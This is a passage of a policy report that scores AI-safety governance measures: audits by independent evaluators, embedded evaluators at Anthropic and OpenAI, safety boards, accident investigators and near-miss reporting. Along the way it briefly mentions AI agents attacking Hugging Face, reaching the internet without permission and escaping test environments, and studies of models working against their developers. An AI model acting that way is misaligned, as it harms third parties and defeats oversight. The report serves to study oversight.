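An AI auditor also reports many facts that someone else can check, such as whether a monitor was running or whether a test gives the same result twice. A second team could repeat a random fifth of these checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat. That would discourage false reports, but it would not measure how much danger remains when all the reports are accurate.

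The penalties also differ. The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution under a regulator that could have their electricity cut off, whereas an AI developer that fails a voluntary audit risks little more than bad publicity and lost customers. If the developer can also keep the report secret, it may have no reason to change anything.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to examine. Random assignment works best with a long list of candidates, but for some questions about frontier models there might be only two or three.

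### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and later that month both companies signed the White House Accord.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six independent evaluators from METR had started working inside the company. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models, because Anthropic worries about leaks to other companies that use the same evaluators. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic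 can remove passages only if they fall into narrow categories set in advance, and METR can tell the public if it thinks the cuts go too far.

Not every evaluator has these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit at the lowest level, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic decides each evaluator's level, so it still has some control over what the public learns.

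OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. According to thezvi, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether monitoring would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

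thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get the resources OpenAI thinks each assessment needs instead of the general access an employee has. The criticism is fair. An evaluator who can see only the material relevant to an agreed question is unlikely to discover that it was the wrong question.

Both companies have gone further than the short pre-release tests that were common until recently, and their arrangements have some features of AAL-2. But each company chose its own evaluators, the practice that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

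### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers this fall, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who say the company fired them for being outspoken or for their contact with outside safety groups. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with breaking the story.

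Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

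OpenAI stands by its explanation that the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. Its statement, which Financial Express reproduced, referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps individual employment matters private.

OpenAI has not made its evidence public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but that has not happened. METR was among the four organizations that signed agreements in November. It is harder to check whether colleagues have stopped speaking openly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones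 for messages to outside groups.

The terms of Apollo's assessment make this more of a problem. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. But an employee might reasonably decide that talking is not worth the risk if the information may never be published. A written rule on what staff may tell auditors, with protection for anyone who follows it, would help both employees and the company.

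### The argument over money

Assessors of AI developers get their funding from both philanthropy and the companies. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even a completely honest Accenture evaluator might know that a harsh report could upset a valuable partner.

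Evaluators who refuse a company's money are still not fully independent of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators also need access to future models, which the developer can withhold from anyone who embarrasses it.

Financial auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier AI developers, all paying the same amount, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. To stay below those thresholds, it would need other clients or a different source of funds.

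Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But that incentive is weaker for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $500 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million.

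A levy is closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested. If six companies each paid $2 million a year, the fund could spend $1.5 million auditing each company and have $3 million left for repeat checks and administration. The companies would have to give up control of the fund, or they would indirectly choose the auditor.

Governments could require some of this by law. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must already get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. In California, the 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and the 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Both bills could keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat had certified its auditors for years and still got false reports. Certification is not enough if a company can keep choosing the auditor it likes best.

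### Scoring the minimum version

The minimum version is a yearly audit of the developer's practices by a body that the developer neither selects nor pays directly. An industry fund could choose the auditor, preferably at random from a list of qualified organizations. The auditor needs access to internal models, records and staff, and publishes a summary that the developer cannot veto.

The audit fee might be $1 million or more. If three engineers spent three months preparing access and answering questions, and the auditor interviewed 60 employees for two hours each, the audit would take about ten months of staff time. It would not have to delay a release, because it covers the company's practices over the whole year. A serious finding could delay one, but that delay would be useful.

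There is some direct evidence that external scrutiny works at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues report that UK and US government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring. But the companies cooperated with these outsiders, and there is no known case yet of an AI developer accepting an auditor it had no part in choosing.

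The evidence from other fields would score 4 if applied only to those fields. Two strong studies measured harm, but they tested different practices, so neither replicated the other. The score for frontier AI falls to 2. It loses one point because the risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than injuries or pollution, and another because a voluntary audit has no regulator behind it. A law with real penalties would remove the second deduction and raise the score to 3.

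If the developer both selects and pays the auditor, reversibility rises to 4, because the company can decline to renew the contract, while cost stays at 4. Mechanism falls to 2, since Gujarat's old system shows how easily such auditors start trying to please their clients. It stays above 1 because outside evaluators have published embarrassing findings about AI companies that invited them in. Evidence falls to 1, because the best study of the subject found that this arrangement produced unreliable reports.

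| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 | 3–4 | A yearly audit takes roughly one employee's time and a fee of about $1 million or more, and need not delay a release. |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2–4 | A company could leave a voluntary industry fund within about a year, but doing so would mean breaking a public promise. |
| Plausibility of mechanism | 4 | 3–4 | Outsiders have found weaknesses that AI developers then fixed, although no developer has yet accepted an auditor chosen by someone else. |
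| Evidence from other fields | 2 | 2–3 | Random inspections reduced injuries and independent auditors reduced pollution, but AI risk is harder to measure and a voluntary audit carries no legal penalties. |

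## Independent safety boards

An auditor can warn that a developer is taking a serious risk, but someone else has to decide whether to stop. If that decision belongs to the managers who want to release the model, the warning may have little effect. An independent safety board can make the decision instead of management.

The name covers bodies with very different powers:

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can dissolve it |
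|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of the company's directors | The full board | What management reports, plus anything the committee's own staff find | A release or training run, if the committee has a veto | The full board, unless a legal agreement protects the committee |
| Outside oversight body | Usually the company at first, and later the body's own members or trustees | What the company has agreed to share | Only the kinds of decision the company has agreed to hand over | The company, although a charter and secure funding can make this slow |
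| Public accident investigator | The government | Records, equipment and witnesses, by legal order if necessary | Nothing, because it only makes recommendations | The legislature |

### Committees of directors

A company's directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so a committee of directors has more authority than any safety team, but much less time. Four directors who each spent two days a month on safety would work a combined 96 days a year. Three full-time staff would add about 660 days.

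There is little research on whether board safety committees prevent accidents, but a change in stock-exchange rules let researchers study independent directors. From 2003, some companies had to add directors with no ties to management. Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* describes how Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared injury records from 1996 to 2008 at 377 companies. The new rules applied to 88 of them, and the others already had independent boards.

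Guo and Wang concluded that independent directors made workplaces safer. They report two likely reasons in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). The affected companies spent more on safety relative to their assets and sales, and they more often tied the chief executive's pay to safety. According to Legal Dive, the researchers think managers tend to underinvest in safety, and that directors who owe their seats to shareholders have more reason to correct this.

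That reasoning applies less well to AI. An injured worker costs a company money, so shareholders can gain from preventing the injury. But much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the company, and shareholders might prefer a fast release. Directors of an AI developer therefore need to be independent of investors as well as management.

Safety committees of workers and managers, which operate well below board level, have a mixed record. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, evaluated a 5 percent insurance discount for firms with a certified committee. Injury rates at those firms did not fall faster than elsewhere, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. But Smitha, Kirk and colleagues, in *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates*, linked state rules requiring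 safety committees to less severe injuries in manufacturing between 1992 and 1997. Both results reveal little about what directors could do about an AI model.

Boeing is a more relevant case. Its board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, of which Boeing had no record, and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place.

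The committee had existed for more than four years when the accident happened. Directors are unlikely to spot missing factory paperwork in a presentation by management, so they would need someone at the factory to compare the records with the aircraft. One accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since it may have prevented others.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Altman left the committee in September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said then that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release together with the full board.

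OpenAI's safety committee became harder to abolish in October 2025 because of conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for letting OpenAI restructure its business. Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, its chair cannot sit on the company's board, and the committee can require extra protections or halt a release.

The committee has used its power to delay models. When Fortune (2025) covered the restructuring, Kolter would not tell reporters whether the committee had ever done so. But in May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes the testimony from the trial transcript.

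This appears to be the only public record of a safety board delaying an AI model. It leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, so readers can't tell a two-day delay over missing test results from a two-month delay over a dangerous capability.

It is also unclear what part the committee played in OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, on how the model fell short. Neither mentions the committee. If employees stopped the release before the directors had to, that reflects well on the employees but doesn't show whether the committee is effective.

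The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, whereas the committee's best-documented powers concern releases. The committee also has a contractual right to approve decisions about safety and security, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it covers. In November, OpenAI wrote only that the committee "may" oversee decisions at each stage of a model's life.

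It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The nonprofit has, however, hired people to run its grantmaking. Without staff, the committee's part-time members depend largely on managers for information.

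Most of the nonprofit's directors also have divided loyalties. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second director who isn't on the company's board. Both directors who joined in July run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

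OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they then appealed to the committee because it is responsible for safety. A committee with its own investigators could ask the trio's former colleagues in confidence whether they still felt free to speak. One without staff would probably have to ask the managers who dismissed the three.

### The board crisis of November 2023

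OpenAI's directors had already tried to use a much greater power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had lost their confidence. Altman had helped design the structure that left them with no legal duty to make money for shareholders. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return. He was chief executive again five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

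The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but most of the research company's employees threatened to quit, which would have left the directors with little to control. The directors also gave only a vague explanation in public, so employees and investors had little reason to take their side.

The crisis did not directly test a safety veto. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Former directors have testified that they raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, as Courthouse News reported during the Musk trial, but that is separate from why they dismissed Altman.

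A board may find a narrow power easier to use than a broad one. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a four-week delay, especially if the directors explained it. Kolter's testimony fits this, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the two delays cost the company.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people can post. Meta has to comply when the Board orders it to restore or remove a post, but the Board's recommendations on broader policy are not binding. Meta funds the Board through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to cut off the money after an unwelcome decision.

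*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Partial adoption could mean a small change in response to a large proposal, and the count does not measure whether users suffered less harm.

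Because the Oversight Board's binding decisions concern individual posts, Meta has kept control of its larger choices. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful content. Three months later the Board criticized Meta for acting hastily, but it had no power to stop the changes. A similar body for AI might overrule a chatbot's refusal to answer a question but have no say in whether the company releases its next model.

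An AI safety board would also have to work faster. The Board has decided about 35 cases a year since it began accepting them in 2020, and it normally allows up to 90 days for each. Frontier AI developers' major releases are only about 110 days apart, so a 90-day review would delay a new model for most of the time before its successor was ready. The Board also has a faster procedure for urgent cases, which would suit a dispute over one dangerous test better than a full review of a model.

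Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create independent bodies that make binding decisions and publish their reasons. They recommend funding that the company cannot withdraw, and fixed, staggered terms for members, whom the company could remove only for cause. They also recommend judging companies by standards that management cannot rewrite when the standards become inconvenient. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in promoting their own institution as a model, although they describe it as far from perfect.

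Secure funding and fixed terms would transfer to AI fairly easily, but standards would be harder. The Oversight Board can rely on international human rights law, which courts and scholars have interpreted for decades. AI developers have no comparable body of law on how much risk of losing control of a model is acceptable. Publishing the reasons for a board's decisions would help develop one and let outsiders judge whether a delay had been worthwhile.

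### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that chooses company directors instead of deciding individual cases. Anthropic says the Trust has five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and that it is set up to keep them free of financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

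Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, initially one of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, as Kingston noted in an online discussion of the trust's influence. The trust kept the power to elect and remove a majority of directors when Anthropic listed its shares on November 19.

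The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule management. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that, under the final prospectus, the trustees appoint directors and give advice but do not set strategy. That arrangement might help in a long dispute over the company's direction, but it is a slow way to stop a model due for release next week.

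Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a company they control, hold 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That includes electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Zvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

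Yoshino and Lemos made related complaints in July, before Anthropic published its prospectus. They wrote that the trust's governing agreement was secret, that trustees served only one-year terms, and that shareholders had poorly understood powers to override them. Short terms matter less when trustees choose their own successors, but a trustee who expects to be overruled may not object.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. No public record shows this committee, the trust or the directors chosen by the trust stopping or delaying a model. They may have influenced decisions in private, but outsiders cannot count that as evidence.

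### Accident investigators

The NTSB started in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also included the aviation regulator. Congress cut those ties in 1975 so that investigators could freely criticize the department. After the door-plug accident, the NTSB faulted the regulator's oversight as well as Boeing. If the investigators had worked for the regulator, they would have had to publish that finding about their own agency.

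The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party. Investigators can demand documents and testimony, and companies involved in an accident provide technical help but do not write the conclusions. Lawyers cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which lets investigators draw conclusions without deciding who should pay. But the members' independence has limits. President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025.

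The NTSB makes recommendations but cannot ground an aircraft or change a rule. By its own count, regulators, companies and others have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations, though some took a long time. The board spent decades calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions before Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

A high adoption rate does not show how many accidents the recommendations prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control have also improved for other reasons. Investigators may also avoid recommending changes they expect everyone to reject.

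Congress used a similar design for the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, but the board has been less effective. Congress created it in 1990, but it did not begin work until 1998, and its budget is about a tenth of the NTSB's. From May 2020 until early 2022 it had only one member and a backlog of unfinished investigations. The Trump administration has repeatedly proposed closing it. In 2006 the board asked the workplace safety regulator for a general rule on explosive dust, and ten years later the regulator still had not issued one. To be effective, a legally independent investigator also needs enough money and a regulator willing to act.

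The United States has no equivalent investigator for AI. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, but the commission is looking for violations of consumer protection law. A company under that kind of investigation has good reason to have its lawyers answer for it. METR and Redwood Research could focus on what the agents had done in July, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation.

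A public investigator could demand the logs from an AI accident and compare accidents at different companies. It would still need to hear about the accidents, which depends partly on near-miss reporting.

### Scoring the three forms

The outside body scored here can make binding decisions about releases, and the public investigator has powers like the NTSB's. The investigator's cost score covers only a developer's costs, since taxpayers would fund the investigator.

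| Form | Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside body | Cost | 2 | 1–3 | It needs permanent staff and secure funding, and its reviews could delay a release by weeks or months. |
| Outside body | Reversibility | 2 | 1–3 | A charter and irrevocable funding protect its independence by making it hard to dissolve. |
| Outside body | Plausibility of mechanism | 2 | 2–3 | Meta obeys rulings on individual posts, but no AI developer has given an outside body a veto over releases, and reviews may be too slow. |
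| Outside body | Evidence from other fields | 1 | 1–2 | The Oversight Board's record covers compliance but not harm, so the low score reflects missing studies. |
| Public investigator | Cost | 4 | 3–4 | A developer mainly has to keep records and provide staff time after an accident. |
| Public investigator | Reversibility | 1 | 1–2 | Legal powers require a statute, which only the legislature can repeal. |
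| Public investigator | Plausibility of mechanism | 3 | 3–4 | Outsiders reconstructed much of the July incident from OpenAI's records, but nobody has shown that such findings prevent accidents at other developers. |
| Public investigator | Evidence from other fields | 1 | 1–2 | Organizations adopt most NTSB recommendations, but the effect on accidents is hard to separate from other improvements, so the low score reflects missing studies. |

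A public investigator might do more good than either of the other bodies because every developer could learn from its reports, but companies cannot create one by themselves. The minimum version is therefore a committee of directors with a veto and its own staff, which a developer could set up within months. The board committee in the White House Accord could meet this minimum if companies gave it a veto and its own staff.

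A safety committee of three or four directors would be enough, provided none is an executive or represents a large investor. It would need about three full-time staff, including at least one AI specialist, with direct access to test results, incident records and employees. It could stop a release, a training run or a risky test, and would publish the number of delays and the main reasons for them. The company would publicly promise to keep the committee for at least a year, so that managers could not get rid of it after its first veto.

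The committee's staff matter as much as the veto. Suppose a developer has ten serious problems a year and managers report six of them to the committee. If the staff find half of the rest, the committee learns about eight. Without staff, the committee would see only what management showed it, so the mechanism score would fall to 2.

A record of no delays would be a reason to investigate. If one release in ten deserves a delay, a committee that catches 80 percent of those cases has a 19 percent chance of going through 20 releases without delaying any, compared with 82 percent for a committee that catches 10 percent. These rates are invented, and a developer with very careful managers might have no releases that need delaying. The developer should therefore also count how often the committee's staff find a serious problem that management had not reported. If the staff find none while auditors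 or journalists keep finding such problems, the developer should replace the staff or give them better access.

These are the scores for the minimum version:

| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 | 3–4 | The committee needs only a few staff, and it delays work only when it has an objection or needs more information. |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2–4 | The full board could disband the committee after the promised year, but a legal agreement like OpenAI's would make this slower. |
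| Plausibility of mechanism | 3 | 2–4 | OpenAI's committee has delayed models, but nobody has publicly shown that a committee's own staff find dangers that management missed. |
| Evidence from other fields | 1 | 1–2 | One natural experiment linked independent directors to safer workplaces, but it did not test safety committees or harm to outsiders, so the low score reflects missing studies. |

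## Near-miss reporting

Auditors, safety boards and accident investigators can only act on problems they know about. Near-miss reporting helps them learn about more problems before anyone gets hurt. A near miss might be two aircraft passing too close to each other, or an AI agent reaching the internet without permission but doing no damage.

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to NASA (2021).

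### From a pilot's report to a repair

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a program to collect such warnings in 1975. The program received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, and the pilots' union insisted that someone else receive the reports. The union suggested NASA, which opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with the FAA in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and grants immunity, while NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots.

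NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to each report. For example, a pilot taxiing in bad weather might nearly turn onto closed pavement because she can hardly see the X painted on it. She submits a form online or by mail. Two analysts screen it within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine it with any other reports of the same event, and one of them may phone her to clear up a detail. They then return the strip of the form with her name on it as proof of filing, remove any other identifying details and destroy the original.

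If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 they sent one about such markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge. Pilots elsewhere can learn from these cases through a public database and a monthly newsletter.

The pilot has two protections. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using her report to punish her, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions:

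- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She filed her report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she should have known about it.

A pilot who breaks rules on purpose gains no immunity by reporting it. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

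By the end of 2023, ASRS had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. It has no authority to fix hazards, so an alert helps only if an airport, an airline or the FAA acts on it. NASA publishes figures on reports, alerts and newsletter readers, but these don't measure how many accidents the system prevented.

### What one year of reports can show

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a change in their number shows up sooner. Suppose a developer has 50 near misses in one year, adopts a new practice and has 25 the next year. A z-score measures the difference against the variation that chance alone would produce. If the events are independent, it is

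z = (50 − 25) / √(50 + 25) ≈ 2.9.

Statisticians usually treat a z-score above 1.96 as unlikely to be due to chance, so one year before the change and one year after it are enough.

Accidents take far longer. If they fall from 0.5 a year to 0.25, the expected score over T years on each side is

z = 0.25T / √(0.75T) ≈ 0.29√T.

The expected z-score reaches 2.9 only when T is 100, so the developer would need a century of records from before the change and another century from after it. Even then, because the actual counts would vary, the developer would have about an 82 percent chance of passing the 1.96 threshold. The earlier estimate of about forty years assumed that the developer already knew its old accident rate exactly.

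AI agents often cause near misses in groups, so the near-miss count is less informative than it looks. If every faulty test produces five near misses, the developer has had only ten independent events in the first year and five in the second, and the z-score for the change falls to 1.3. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be sensible to count the attack as one event.

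A developer also has to allow for how much its agents work when it interprets near-miss counts. ASRS reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline fleet. A developer that runs half as many agents may likewise have fewer near misses without being any safer.

### Why the count can mislead

Staff never report every near miss, and the share they report can change. For example, if the number of near misses halves while staff become twice as likely to report them, a count of 50 reports stays at 50.

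| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True number of near misses | 200 | 100 |
| Share that staff report | 25% | 50% |
| Staff reports | 50 | 50 |
| Near misses that automatic monitors catch | 40 | 20 |
| Near misses in both records | 10 | 10 |

Mistaking a fall in near-miss reports for improved safety is more dangerous than mistaking a rise for a decline in safety. The count can fall because a manager punished someone for filing a report and colleagues stopped filing them.

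A developer can estimate the total number of near misses by comparing staff reports with automatic monitors. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and checking how many turn up both times. The developer multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which is the number of near misses that appear in both sources. In the example, that gives 50 × 40 / 10 = 200 near misses in the first year and 50 × 20 / 10 = 100 in the second. The method assumes that the two sources are independent. If both tend to catch the most dramatic events, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

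An accurate count of near misses helps predict accidents only if the ratio between the two stays about the same. The idea of a fixed ratio comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing events at the bottom would prevent a proportional number of deaths at the top.

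Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, objected in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check Heinrich's original data and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. For example, preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent explosions like the one that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

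Heinrich's triangle also has some support. In *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Yorio and Moore used records from more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that less severe injuries helped predict deaths. This finding could help a regulator decide which mines to inspect first, but it doesn't mean halving minor injuries would halve deaths.

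An AI developer could easily make BP's mistake. If 40 of its 50 near misses are agents reading files they should not have opened, stricter file permissions could halve the total without making it harder for an agent to escape onto the internet. The developer could count only escapes from test environments, which have more in common with a serious accident. But if these fell from eight a year to four, it would need about six years of data from before the drop and six from after it to reach a z-score of 2.9. The most relevant near misses are also the rarest, so counting them gives a much smaller statistical advantage than a fall from 50 to 25 would.

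### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of the results. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined what changed after hospitals introduced reporting.

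Some hospitals changed their procedures because of the reports, but the review found little evidence that harm to patients decreased or that managers dealt with the deeper causes of errors. The reviewers concluded that reporting could work better if hospitals clearly defined what counts as an incident, let clinical teams rather than a central department run the system, and made it part of a wider safety program.

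Carl Macrae, who has studied how airlines handle close calls, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals adopted aviation's incident reporting but neglected the investigation that makes it useful. Many hospitals collected as many reports as possible and treated the totals as a measure of safety, although the totals depend on what staff choose to report. Airline investigators look for reports that surprise them, find out what happened and make sure someone responds.

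Macrae's argument fits the problems with counting reports. One report of a new kind of escape could be enough to prevent an accident, and a thousand reports may be useless if nobody has time to investigate them. However, his explanation has not been tested much. A test would need to compare harm to patients in hospitals that investigate reports thoroughly with harm in similar hospitals that only collect them.

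### Near misses that look like successes

People may not report a near miss because they don't recognize it as one. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had participants read about a manager who skipped safety checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another luck saved it from a problem caused by a design flaw, and in a third the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one who lost the spacecraft, although all three made the same decisions. In another task, people who knew about earlier near misses took more risks with a simulated Mars rover.

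The wording of a report may reduce this bias. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people became more careful if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but took more risks if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. A reporting form could therefore ask what prevented serious harm and what would have followed if that had failed. The experiments used hypothetical choices, so it is less certain that a better form would change the decisions of engineers with a deadline.

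Even aviation, which has one of the best reporting systems, can ignore near misses. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB then examined data from October 2021 to December 2024 and found that helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

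The FAA had access to data on these encounters before the collision. In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the probable causes included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. They also included its failure to review the route and the available data regularly and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision. More reports would probably not have helped. The FAA needed someone whose job was to study the data and who could get the route moved.

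The head of an airport executives' association told a Senate hearing on close calls that pilots, controllers and others sometimes withhold information from airports because public-records laws could force the airports to release it. According to AVweb, the association wants Congress to ban airports from disclosing this data to most outsiders. A ban could encourage reporting, but it could also keep the public from learning that an airport had ignored a danger.

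### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting laws

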